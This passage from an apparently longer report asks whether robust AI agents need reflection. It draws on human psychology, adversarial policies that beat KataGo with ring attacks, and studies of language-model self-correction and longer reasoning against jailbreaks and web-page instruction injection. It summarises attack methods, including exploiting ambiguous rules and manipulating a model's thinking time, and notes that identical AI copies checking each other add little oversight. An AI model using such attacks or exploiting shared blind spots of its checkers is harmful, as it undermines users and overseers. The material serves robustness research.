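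Turner also cited humans as support for his account of how an agent chooses what to think about. He complained that researchers tend to dismiss people as "hacky kludges" who can teach us little about alignment, as he once did. People do come to care about things in the world, such as their friends, so there must be an explanation of how this happens, whereas we don't know whether there is any way to build an evaluator that withstands a superintelligent agent.

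If people are robust despite flawed values, that one example is enough to show that a robust agent doesn't need flawless values. But it can't show that a robust agent needs reflection, because it doesn't include any agents that don't reflect. At most it shows that reflection can be enough when combined with everything else people have, including short lives, limited strength and other people who object to what they do. Even then it isn't always enough, since some people reflect a great deal and still join cults or gamble away their savings.

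Pope's other example, ChatGPT, supports a different conclusion. By early 2023, users had found many ways to make it misbehave, but people who weren't trying to break it mostly had no trouble, because the system did nothing to bring about those situations itself. Pope added that such systems, unlike people, did not deliberately avoid bad inputs, which he thought was because they rarely had any influence over what they would see next. So by his account, ChatGPT did fairly well without this kind of reflection because nothing in it was searching for its weak points.

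The same is true of another of his examples. The human visual system learns to predict what it will see, and it could make its predictions perfect by causing the person to sit in a dark room all day. People don't do this, and hardly anyone has needed to reason about it to avoid it. Human robustness may therefore have two sources: a lack of interest in exploiting one's own errors, which doesn't require reflection, and an ability to foresee and avoid them, which does.

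### Rules of thumb and the strategies that manage them

Cognitive scientists have made a fuller case for reflection under the name of wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2024) starts from problems that calculation can't settle. The values at stake may have no common scale, for example, or nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes. The situation may be far outside anyone's experience, or the best answer may take too long to compute. The paper argues that people handle such problems with two layers of strategies.

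The lower layer contains *object-level strategies*, which propose answers. Many are rules of thumb, such as avoiding the worst-case scenario. Others are stories about how events will probably unfold, or formal procedures such as a doctor's risk score. These strategies often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". The upper layer contains *metacognitive strategies*, which find the information that a rule needs, choose between conflicting rules and check whether the result makes sense.

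In one of the article's examples, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, recognizes that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether the case is too unusual for his advice to apply, and then takes it. In another, Willa tells her quarrelling children to compromise for the sake of their relationship. She would question this advice if one child were taking advantage of the other.

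Willa's check is the closest to the dispute about diamonds. Her rule works in ordinary cases and fails in a few others, which a second process catches. A diamond-making agent with a similar check might ask whether a month's budget could produce 50,000 diamonds. Asking this could expose forgeries that someone had sold it. But if the stones are lookalikes that satisfy the agent's values, the agent will correctly conclude that the budget can produce 50,000 of them.

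Johnson and colleagues call a system robust if it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, isn't systematically wrong, and can handle unfamiliar inputs. They expect metacognition to help with all three. A wise AI system would reject strategies that gave wildly inconsistent answers in similar cases, look for gaps in its training data, and lower its confidence in unfamiliar situations.

Their argument about safety has two parts. First, a system with accurate confidence can recognize when it is likely to fail, which would help prevent mistakes such as bad surgery or bad tax advice. The second part concerns goals. People disagree about values, and today's values may look wrong to later generations, so Johnson and colleagues suggest teaching AI systems good ways of reasoning instead of the "right" values. One such strategy is a bias towards inaction, in which the system doesn't act if the action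 risks harm according to any of several human norms. This is close to minimax choice and has the same drawback, that one overly strict norm can block a good action. Johnson and colleagues rely on metacognition to keep the rule sensible, with the system learning what the conflicting norms are and avoiding overconfidence.

The article is an opinion piece that reasons by analogy with people, and it reports no experiment comparing a wise system with an ordinary one. It also attributes some of the robustness to the lower layer, because simple rules sometimes beat full analysis in unfamiliar conditions. A rule that uses only the most important facts is less likely to fit chance patterns in past data. The article also notes that most models of wisdom include concern for others as well as metacognition. An agent could have the metacognitive skills without the concern, and it would then manage its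 strategies very well in pursuit of a bad goal.

### What people know about their own mistakes

Most tests of metacognition measure confidence. A person makes many small judgements, such as which of two patches is brighter, and says after each one how sure she is. Researchers can then measure separately how good she is at the task and how well she knows when she is right.

Suppose Ana and Ben each get 70 out of 100 judgements right, and each feels sure about 60 of them. Ana is right on 55 of her 60 and on only 15 of the other 40. Ben is right on 42 of his 60 and on 28 of the other 40, so he is right 70% of the time whether or not he feels sure. If both act only when they feel sure, Ana's error rate falls from 30% to about 8%, while Ben's stays at 30%. This kind of self-knowledge lowers an agent's error rate only if the agent is right more often when it feels sure.

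Real people usually fall somewhere in between, and one part of the mind can detect errors that another part misses. The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) had skilled typists copy words while a computer secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted others. The typists tended to take the blame for the inserted mistakes and the credit for the corrected words, but their fingers slowed after real mistakes and not after inserted ones. An automatic process was tracking the errors accurately even though the typists' conscious reports followed what was on the screen.

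The philosopher Hilary Kornblith used evidence of this kind to argue in 2012 that philosophers overrate reflection. Ambardekar, who defends reflection, divides Kornblith's case into two arguments. The first is that reflection can be reliable only if people can tell why they believe what they do, and psychology shows that they often can't. In a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers judged the quality of stockings laid out in a row and chose those at the right-hand end about four times as often as those at the left. When asked why, they mentioned the knit, the weave or the workmanship. In an older experiment, people solved a problem with the help of a hint and then said the solution had just "dawned" on them.

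This is a problem for Turner's account, in which an agent stays safe by predicting which thoughts and situations would mislead it. Reflection protects people best from the weaknesses they already know about. A shopper who doesn't know that the order of the stockings affects his choice has no reason to walk round to the other end of the table.

Ambardekar replies that people can correct a belief without knowing where it came from. For example, a detective who believes the butler is guilty because of a prejudice may examine his own reasons, invent respectable ones, and miss the prejudice. But if he goes back to the evidence, he may discover that the butler's employer planted some of it, and so reach the truth without ever learning why he suspected the butler.

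The reply is correct but limited. It reduces the self-knowledge that reflection requires, since a diamond-making agent could retest a suspicious stone in a different light without understanding its own network. But if the detective's prejudice also affects how he reads the evidence the second time, he will blame the butler again. Ambardekar accepts that this is a separate worry, which is the subject of the second argument.

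### Thinking alone and thinking with others

Kornblith's second argument is that reflection rarely changes minds for the better. People remember evidence for what they already believe, accept new evidence for it easily and find reasons to reject evidence against it. When they stop to examine a belief, they usually end up approving of it, which Kornblith called an exercise in "self-congratulation", and they may hold it more firmly than before.

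Ambardekar accepts this for the sake of argument but says it applies to people reflecting alone. People are poor at finding faults in their own reasoning and much better at finding them in other people's. In a 2016 experiment by Trouche and colleagues, participants gave arguments for their answers and later judged arguments that supposedly came from other participants, one of which was really their own. More than half of those who didn't realize this rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid, so they were able to find mistakes they had missed when they made the argument themselves.

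Groups do better on some puzzles too. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines would need to make 100 widgets. Most people say 100 minutes. The answer is five, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes. According to figures Ambardekar takes from a book by David McRaney, 83% of people working alone get at least one question wrong and about a third get all three wrong, while nobody in groups of three or more gets any wrong.

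A perfect score is surprising. If 17% of people get everything right and a third get everything wrong, people working alone answer at most about half of the questions correctly. In a random group of three, at least one time in eight, no member would have answered a given question correctly alone. To score perfectly, such small groups would have to adopt the right answer when a member had it and work it out together when nobody did. Ambardekar cites research in which groups do this, but "nobody gets any wrong" still sounds more like a summary of a strong tendency than an exact result.

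*The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues that reflection improves beliefs only when something outside the reflection can correct it, which could explain why other people help so much. People constantly take in new sights and sounds, act and see what happens, and hear objections from others. Even someone thinking alone forgets things, drifts off and returns to the problem with a slightly different view. The paper focuses on language models that reread their own text with nothing new to check it against, but its point about people can be considered separately. That point only partly fits the experiment with the disguised arguments, because those participants received no new facts and just stopped treating the argument as theirs.

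Talking to others doesn't always help. Ambardekar reports that disagreement about arithmetic or geography usually changes someone's mind, but disagreement about religion, politics or morality can make people more stubborn. Decades of public debate helped to end slavery in the British colonies, but debate in the United States didn't settle the question, and the country went to war. Ambardekar claims only that reflecting with others works better than reflecting alone under certain conditions, such as moderate disagreement and a mixture of viewpoints.

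An example from New Haven, Connecticut, shows what a mixed group can add. Residents, police, engineers and accountants met to discuss a neighbourhood with a serious mugging problem. The first idea was to park a police car at the corner of the dangerous block, but the group eventually settled on solar lamps for a bridge, which apparently worked very well. This is only one case, and nobody knows what the police would have tried next on their own.

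This matters for the argument from human beings because the agent in Turner's account reflects alone, and people tend to reflect less well alone than with others.

### Getting by without reflection

People do many things well with hardly any reflection. An experienced driver brakes for a child without first considering whether her own judgment is reliable. She can do this on unfamiliar roads and in unfamiliar cars, so the habit is robust in the ordinary sense, although she may have needed a lot of attention to acquire it.

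Animals are examples of agents whose behavior developed with less deliberation. A reed warbler finds food for its chicks in good and bad summers by following tendencies that it never examines. The same tendencies make it feed a young cuckoo several times its own size, because a gaping mouth and begging calls are enough to trigger feeding. The warbler's policy copes with changes in weather but not with the cuckoo chick, a lookalike that evolved to exploit the warbler.

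Natural selection can provide some protection even against opponents. Many birds that cuckoos target have evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong, and some cuckoos have evolved eggs that match more closely. The defence took many generations and works against only one kind of cheat, but no bird had to reason about its own gullibility. (Animals aren't a perfectly clean comparison, since Johnson and colleagues note that researchers can use confidence tests on some of them too.)

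A striking human example is the preparation of bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Communities in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for days before baking them. Cooks learn these steps from their elders and need not know about the poison or what each step does to it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the example well known as a case where a culture's methods contain knowledge that its members lack.

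A thoughtful cook might do worse. Boiling the root removes the bitter taste and prevents most of the immediate sickness, so a cook who tested this shorter method on herself would probably feel fine and conclude that the remaining work was pointless. The damage from small doses of cyanide builds up over years, so she would have trouble connecting it with a meal. Her reasoning would be sensible given what she could observe, but her family would be safer if she did as her grandmother told her.

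This shows that robust behaviour does not always require the agent itself to reflect, though someone may have had to reflect earlier. People may have discovered some of the steps by thinking about them, and other steps may have survived because the families that used them were healthier. Johnson and colleagues count such inherited rules among the object-level strategies and treat them as part of wisdom.

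Inherited practices have much the same limits as the warbler's habits. The recipe protects people from the roots and diseases their ancestors faced. When traders took cassava to Africa, the full method of preparing it did not always come with it, and cyanide poisoning remains a problem in parts of the continent. Someone who understood the purpose of the steps could have adapted them to a new place, or at least warned people that they mattered.

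### Knowing when to think twice

The examples of the cook and the cardiologist suggest that the useful skill may be knowing when to reflect. In *Strategic Reflectivism In Intelligent Systems*, the philosopher Byrd (2025) takes roughly this view. He argues that one key to intelligence, in people or machines, is switching between intuition and reflection depending on which serves the agent's competing goals. He also warns against treating a model's size or its written chain of thought as a sign that it is reflecting.

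To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a quick judgement is wrong one time in ten, while a careful one is wrong one time in fifty but takes a minute longer. Being careful then prevents eight errors in every hundred judgements. If each error loses an hour, this saves nearly five minutes per judgement on average, well over the extra minute spent. But if each error loses only five minutes, the saving is 24 seconds, and the extra minute isn't worth spending.

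If an agent had to reflect on whether to reflect, and then on whether to do that, and so on, it would never start. So even a highly reflective agent depends on an unreflective process, such as a feeling of surprise or a sense that two rules conflict, to trigger reflection.

This explains some familiar human failures. A good con artist keeps his victim from feeling that anything is odd, so even an intelligent victim may never use the reasoning that would have exposed the con. The cassava cook has the opposite problem, because she starts thinking about a recipe she would have been safer following unchanged. Being better at reflection would not necessarily help either the victim or the cook.

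Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, makes the more ambitious claim that an agent is committed to a norm, as opposed to merely complying with it, if and only if it is capable of *meta-reflection* with respect to that norm. Meta-reflection is the capacity to keep performing as well as one's limits allow by changing one's way of thinking when those limits change. For example, a chess player might calculate long sequences of moves when she has an hour to think, but rely on familiar patterns when she has only a minute left. A committed agent can still make mistakes. The strength of its commitment depends on which limits would make it perform worse than those limits allow.

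Fleig-Goldstein's test uses behaviour because he thinks researchers won't be able to read an AI system's beliefs and desires directly for the foreseeable future. Someone who remembers a list of words has shown some capacity for memory even if nobody has located it in her brain, and he thinks behaviour can reveal meta-reflection in the same way. But a behavioural test is a poor guide to whether robustness requires reflection in this report's sense. If engineers foresaw the relevant limits and wrote a rule for each, a system following those rules could switch at all the right moments without reasoning about its own reasoning. He also defines meta-reflection relative to an aim, so an agent could have the capacity in full and still be firmly committed to making lookalikes.

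### Strong persuasion and limited power

The genie's book is imaginary, but in one experiment an AI system persuaded people more effectively than human persuaders who were paid for success.

Changing one's mind after talking to a machine isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone persuaded this way to give to a good charity may be glad of it a year later. Still, the experiment weakens the argument from human beings. People's record of keeping their values comes mostly from a world where the persuaders were other people, about as clever as they were and with limited time, so it is little evidence of how they would fare against something much better at persuasion.

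Pope's defence was to leave the book shut. This works if the danger is recognizable in advance, and the genie's offer is obviously suspicious. The danger would be much harder to recognize in a helpful assistant that answers questions about tax, recipes and occasionally politics. Refusing to listen to anyone persuasive would also mean ignoring people with good arguments.

Human perception has similar weak points. Experiments on "perceptual wormholes" have found small changes to images that make people see a different kind of object. Ordinary vision works well because such images rarely occur by accident. Similarly, the diamond robot's one-in-a-million error rate was good enough until it met the forger.

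Whether people count as robust also depends on the standard. Evolution gave humans desires that used to lead to children, but people now use contraceptives to have sex without having any. By the standard of reproduction this is a serious failure, but these people are doing what they want and see nothing to correct. Opiate addiction is different because many addicts want to stop. Reflection gives them a reason to seek help, though often not enough strength to give up the drug. Since reflection gives people who use contraceptives no reason to change, their example is more worrying for a designer who wants an agent to keep the designer's goals.

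Humans may be safe agents less because they reflect on their reasoning than because one person can seldom do much harm. If a man sincerely concludes that his neighbour's house belongs to him, the neighbour and the police will stop him from taking it. Johnson and colleagues similarly say that institutions such as governments and markets deal with the problem of aligning people with one another. They suspect that we may need to design good social arrangements for AI systems as well as, or perhaps instead of, aligning them.

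Dictators have the same basic capacity for reflection as their subjects but far fewer people who can stop them, and some have killed millions. People who seize power probably also differ from others in their goals, so this rough comparison doesn't isolate the effect of power. Still, the ability to think about his own thinking probably wouldn't be enough to keep the average person decent if he had unlimited power and no one criticized him.

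Mutual correction can fail when people share a weakness, because they can all accept the same bad argument, just as evaluators that share a flaw can. Strong persuasion might exploit this. But people vary enough in upbringing, interests and temperament that some of their mistakes are different. Five copies of the same AI system might have no such differences, so asking four of them to check the fifth could add very little.

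## Experiments from 2022 to 2026: fixed policies and systems that check themselves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. The program KataGo became far stronger than any human by playing against copies of itself. The copies had the same weaknesses, so a mistake that none of them could exploit might persist through millions of games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such mistakes by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

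### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

For any position, KataGo's neural network suggests likely moves and estimates the chance of winning, so it is both plan generator and evaluator. KataGo can simply play the likeliest move. It can also search first, following possible sequences of moves, estimating the chance of winning at the end of each, and exploring the most promising ones further. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

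The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights. An early version won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. Training this version took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

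KataGo followed the new rule without any reflection of its own, and the rule completely fixed that fault. But the researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different fault. KataGo's evaluations of large groups of stones that form a ring are badly wrong. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Without search, the repaired KataGo lost all 1,048 games. At 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the original version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games.

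The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring. In the notation used earlier, the score S is 0.99, the true value V is close to zero, and the adversary was trained to find positions where the error e is large.

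People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Even without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. In that mode, it turns a position into a move without examining its own judgement. An unreflective policy can therefore work very well, at least in Go, and still lose to an opponent that most teachers of beginners could beat. Casper had this combination of great skill and a stable, exploitable error in mind when he proposed the Achilles Heel hypothesis, although his hypothesis was about much more general systems.

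It is harder to tell whether KataGo loses because it lacks reflection. Amateurs defend against the ring easily, but probably not because they reflect on their reasoning. They have a concept of surrounding that works for a group of any shape, and KataGo's network apparently learned something narrower. A better concept would fix the problem without any reflection. But a person could also lose once, become suspicious of rings, and play more carefully next time. KataGo uses the same network in every game, so it can lose the same way repeatedly.

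### Whether search counts as reflection

Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's search as a form of "self-reflection" and tested how much it helps. KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 with ten million. That five-game difference could easily be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large for that. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware, so few people could use this much search as a defence.

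Search is reflection only in a very limited sense. KataGo chooses which sequences to examine further, but it uses a formula that relies on the same network's estimates. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, it will tend to do the same in thousands of similar positions further ahead, so examining them mostly repeats the mistake. The search corrects the estimate once it reaches the capture. A more reflective program might record that its confidence had collapsed in such positions before, and give that confidence less weight. The experiment didn't include such a program, so it tested the effect of more computation.

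### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the training games from positions where someone was already exploiting a ring. This is a mild form of *adversarial training*, which means training a system on the inputs that make it fail. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of its games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still relied on rings, in a slightly different way.

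In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly. They chose Go because robustness seemed easy to achieve there. The programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and players can explain the ring to a beginner. Playing well in general also doesn't fundamentally conflict with playing well against an adversary.

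Their first defence was the developer's own, which by then had continued for much longer. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they repeatedly trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the older design was to blame. New adversaries beat all three:

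| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
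| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

(The rate of 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research on FAR.AI's website. The adversaries differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show whether KataGo became more or less robust between 2023 and 2024.)

The arms race made KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds, it won nearly all its games against the adversaries it had trained on. The researchers then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computation used to train this version of KataGo. The new adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. More search helped much less against the last adversary from the arms race.

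Most of the new attacks still used rings. A person would barely notice the differences between them and find them all about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo had learned about one kind of ring did not carry over well to the next. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that rings vary in a huge number of ways, including their size and the safety of the stones trapped inside. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but KataGo sees many of them when it plays itself and rarely sees rings. An adversary that finds one flaw in KataGo's play has little reason to look for others, so fixing that flaw leaves the others in place.

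In one new attack, KataGo would give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from taking a stone back. The developer guessed that the network had learned to ignore this rule, even when it decides the game, because in real games the same shape is usually harmless and the rule almost never affects the outcome. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, and search corrects it fairly easily.

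These results suggest that training against known failures protects a policy mainly from those failures. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust. In the arms race, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They also suggested letting the program update itself while an adversary is learning to beat it. Such a program would be more like the person who loses once and becomes suspicious, though it wouldn't need a model of its own weaknesses.

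### Go in 2026

According to the project's news page, KataGo released its first official version with transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for its training games in late August. The developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones, but think that training problems are still holding them back. The developers' announcements don't mention the ring weakness. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues built gives some reason to doubt that changing the design removes it, but that program was a much weaker player, and nobody seems to have published an adversarial test of the new networks.

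In July 2026, a human also beat KataGo in an official match. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone head start in each game, and many experts had thought even one win would be a success. In the deciding game, he focused on securing territory and avoided aggressive fighting, which sounds like ordinary good play rather than an exploit. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with this head start.

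In the match, the best player in the world needed two extra stones to beat KataGo by normal means, while the researcher who knew about the rings could give an earlier version nine stones and still win. A program's strength depends greatly on whether its opponent knows its weaknesses.

Shin also noticed that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. This may be another result of learning from copies of itself. KataGo predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, so its search assigns little value to a trap that it would not fall into, even if a tired human might.

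### What adversarial training does to learned values

Adversarial training can also distort what a policy learns about the actions it doesn't take. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different kind of training from the one used in Go. This kind penalizes a policy if a small change to its input would change its choice, to produce the invariance that engineers try to certify.

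One of Korkmaz's proofs uses two situations a distance of 1 apart, and two possible actions. In terms of the diamond robot, the actions might be digging left and digging right. If the robot must ignore changes in its input of up to 0.05, the true values in the proof are:

| | Dig left | Dig right |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Situation 2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Suppose the robot's estimates of these values are exact in both situations and change linearly between them. In situation 1, digging left is only slightly better than digging right. Shifting the input by about 0.024 towards situation 2 makes the two estimates equal, so the robot isn't invariant to changes of 0.05.

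The robot can become invariant by wrongly estimating the value of its actions. If it estimates digging left in situation 1 at 0.8 and the other action at 0.7, it still digs left, and its input would have to shift a third of the way to situation 2 before its choice changed. But its estimate for digging left is 160 times the true value. This does no harm once the robot is in situation 1, because it makes the right choice there. It could do a lot of harm when the robot is deciding whether to go there, since it might turn down a mine worth 0.5 for one worth 0.005.

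Korkmaz also proves that this training can favour values that put the rejected actions in the wrong order. Suppose, for illustration, that three actions are really worth 1, 0.10 and 0.09. The penalty may push the estimates to 1.1, 0.09 and 0.099. The robot still picks the best action, by a wider margin than before. But if that action becomes impossible, the robot will choose the worst of the three. Korkmaz also trained policies to play Atari games and reports that the values of rejected actions could become as bad as random.

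The proofs show only that such cases exist, in small examples with simple estimates, and they don't apply directly to KataGo's training. But they complicate the idea of building in robustness so that an agent doesn't need to reflect. An agent that doubts its first choice has to compare it with the alternatives. If the training that made its first choice stable also made its estimates of the alternatives less accurate, that comparison will be less reliable.

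### Asking a language model to check its answer

Unlike KataGo, language models can write about their own answers and then revise them. Byrd's warning against taking a written chain of thought as a sign of reflection applies here. A model can produce a convincing critique that has no effect on what it does next, so the useful test is whether the revised answers are better.

In 2023, language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer questions, review their answers for problems, and answer again, without any outside information about whether they had been right. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell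 from about 76% to 38% after one review.

The models did improve if the researchers stopped the process as soon as an answer was correct. On the mathematics problems, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from about 76% to 84%. But the researchers were then judging which answers were correct, which the model couldn't do itself. A model that can't judge this will change some of its right answers as well as some of its wrong ones.

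A little arithmetic explains why a good model can lose by reviewing its work. Let a be its accuracy before the review, r the chance that the review repairs a wrong answer, and d the chance that it damages a right one. Afterwards, the accuracy is

a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × r,

which is an improvement only if (1 − a) × r is greater than a × d. For a model that gets 95.5% right, r must be more than 21 times as large as d. Out of 1,000 answers, only 45 are wrong. Even if the review repaired half of them, it would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than 2.4% of the other 955. The same condition applies to people, and it is one reason why an expert may do well to trust her first impression in familiar cases.

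Huang and colleagues also tested a form of self-criticism in which several copies of a model debate their answers. They compared it with a majority vote among answers the model gave independently. With the same number of answers, the vote did better than the debate. So when a reflective procedure beats a single answer, the improvement may come from the additional attempts. A study of reflection needs to compare it with an unreflective procedure that uses about as much computation, and many studies don't.

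### Second attempts at writing trick questions

Mathematics problems have one right answer, which makes mistakes relatively easy to recognize. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, chose a more open task with clear rules. They asked eight language models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the puzzle about machines and widgets. Each question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, use only simple mathematics, and not copy an existing question. Replacing the widgets in the widget puzzle with cakes, for example, would count as copying.

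The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and several had modes for extended reasoning. In each of 64 sessions, a model wrote four questions. Three language models judged them, and a question failed if any judge found that it broke a rule. The model under test then explained why its questions had failed, wrote itself advice, and tried again with the advice available.

At first, 59 of the 256 questions (23%) were valid. After reflection, the average pass rate was 44.1%. This rate counts the questions that had already passed as well as successful replacements, so reflection could not have lowered it below 23%.

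It can help to ask what would happen if the models just tried again. If a new attempt at each failed question had the same 23% chance of success, the final pass rate would be

0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.41,

which is close to the rate of 0.44 after reflection. The comparison is rough and probably a little too generous to trying again, because the weaker models had more questions to replace. Still, most of the apparent improvement could come from a second chance.

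The two versions of the task gave different results. In half of the sessions, the models had to invent their questions. In the other half, they could look for existing trick questions that weren't part of the test:

| Task | Valid at first | Valid after reflection | Expected from simply trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17% | 28% | 31% |
| Find questions | 29% | 60% | 49% |
| Both | 23% | 44% | 41% |

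(The last column applies the calculation above to each task, and the 60% figure follows from the averages that Weatherhead and colleagues report.) Reflection may have helped somewhat with finding questions, but with inventing them it did no better than a simple second try would be expected to do. This fits the view that self-correction works better when the model can rely on something outside its own reasoning, such as a stock of existing questions.

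The models also tended to repeat their mistakes. Of 120 first failures that the researchers sorted by type, a second attempt broke the same rule in 97 cases, or 81%. Some repetition would happen by chance if one fault, such as copying, was very common. But the study also had models replace their failed questions without writing advice. When those replacements failed, they had the same fault as before 89% of the time, compared with 84 or 85% with advice. A model could apparently write that it had copied a known puzzle, advise itself not to, and then copy another one.

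This condition makes the study a better test of reflection than most, since the models got a second attempt whether or not they reflected. The judges also told the models which questions had failed, and this outside help makes the models' poor results more striking. However, the judges agreed only moderately with human raters, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better, though in this group the models sold for their reasoning did no better than the rest.

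### When self-criticism overcorrects

Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, gave models more guidance on what to look for. Each of six models wrote a draft as a helpful assistant, then examined it as a critic and wrote the final answer, all in one response. In some versions, the critic had tools from law, ethics or psychology, such as a list of common biases. In a simpler version, it reflected on the draft without them.

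Part of the motivation was evidence that language models often miss errors in their own text that they would notice in someone else's. The experiment with disguised arguments showed a similar weakness in people. Changing roles might help a model treat its draft as another writer's work.

Li-Chen and colleagues presented their results at a workshop in October 2025. Criticism improved truthfulness by 6.12% but worsened performance on a test of bias by 6.10%. The models had become too sceptical and replaced conclusions that the context supported with neutral answers. For example, suppose a story states that Maria lost the keys and Tom found them, and someone asks who lost them. A model might correctly answer "Maria", then object that blaming the woman looks prejudiced, and decide that there isn't enough information. That objection would have been useful if the story hadn't mentioned who lost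 the keys.

The condition on r and d predicts these gains and losses. A model that tends to doubt its first answers corrects errors on questions where those answers are often wrong, but spoils correct answers on questions where they are usually right. To get the gains without the losses, it would have to know which kind of question it was facing. Li-Chen and colleagues suggest choosing the critic's tools to suit the task, but whoever chooses them then faces the same problem.

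The criticism was more consistently helpful against attacks. Critics with tools from law, ethics or psychology reduced the success rate of attempts to make the models misbehave by 15 to 25 percentage points compared with simple reflection. The models in both groups wrote a draft, criticized it and revised it, so the benefit probably comes from what the critic looked for, not just from a second look. This is some of the better evidence here that the content of reflection can make a system more robust. But the tools also made the instructions longer and more specific, so the study doesn't fully separate reflection from better instructions. And people decided what the critic should look for.

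### Thinking for longer

OpenAI's reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and engineers can make it longer or shorter. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more thinking makes a model harder to attack, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, varying both the models' thinking time and the attacker's effort. In many of the tests, the share of successful attacks fell as the models thought for longer, often to almost zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these particular attacks.

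This looks better than the result in Go, where KataGo still lost most of its games with ten million visits, possibly because a language model's extra thinking can bring in knowledge that its quick answer left out, such as that an instruction on a web page didn't come from the user. KataGo's search mostly reuses the same mistaken estimate. But the attacks were also very different. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against one victim for thousands of processor-days, and an equally extensive search for attacks on a language model might succeed more often.

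Thinking for longer did not always help. The clearest exception was when the rules were ambiguous about whether the model could answer a request. An attacker could find a version of the request that the rules arguably allowed, and more thought did not reliably make the model refuse it. Attackers could also target the thinking itself, by getting a model to think less than usual or to waste time on unproductive thoughts. In the second case, an unusually long chain of thought could be a sign of an attack.

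The exception for ambiguous rules resembles the problem of the lookalikes. If a model fails to notice a trick that clearly breaks its rules, careful thought can show that it made a mistake by its own standard. But when the rules are ambiguous, careful thought may lead to an answer that fits the rules even though the people who wrote them would have rejected it.

The study tests the effect of more computation, because the researchers varied how long the models thought, not what they thought about. In a longer chain of thought, a model may check more of its earlier steps, pay more attention to the rules, or just do more work on the task. Any of these could explain the improvement, and only some of them are reflection.

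### Training models to reason about rules before they act

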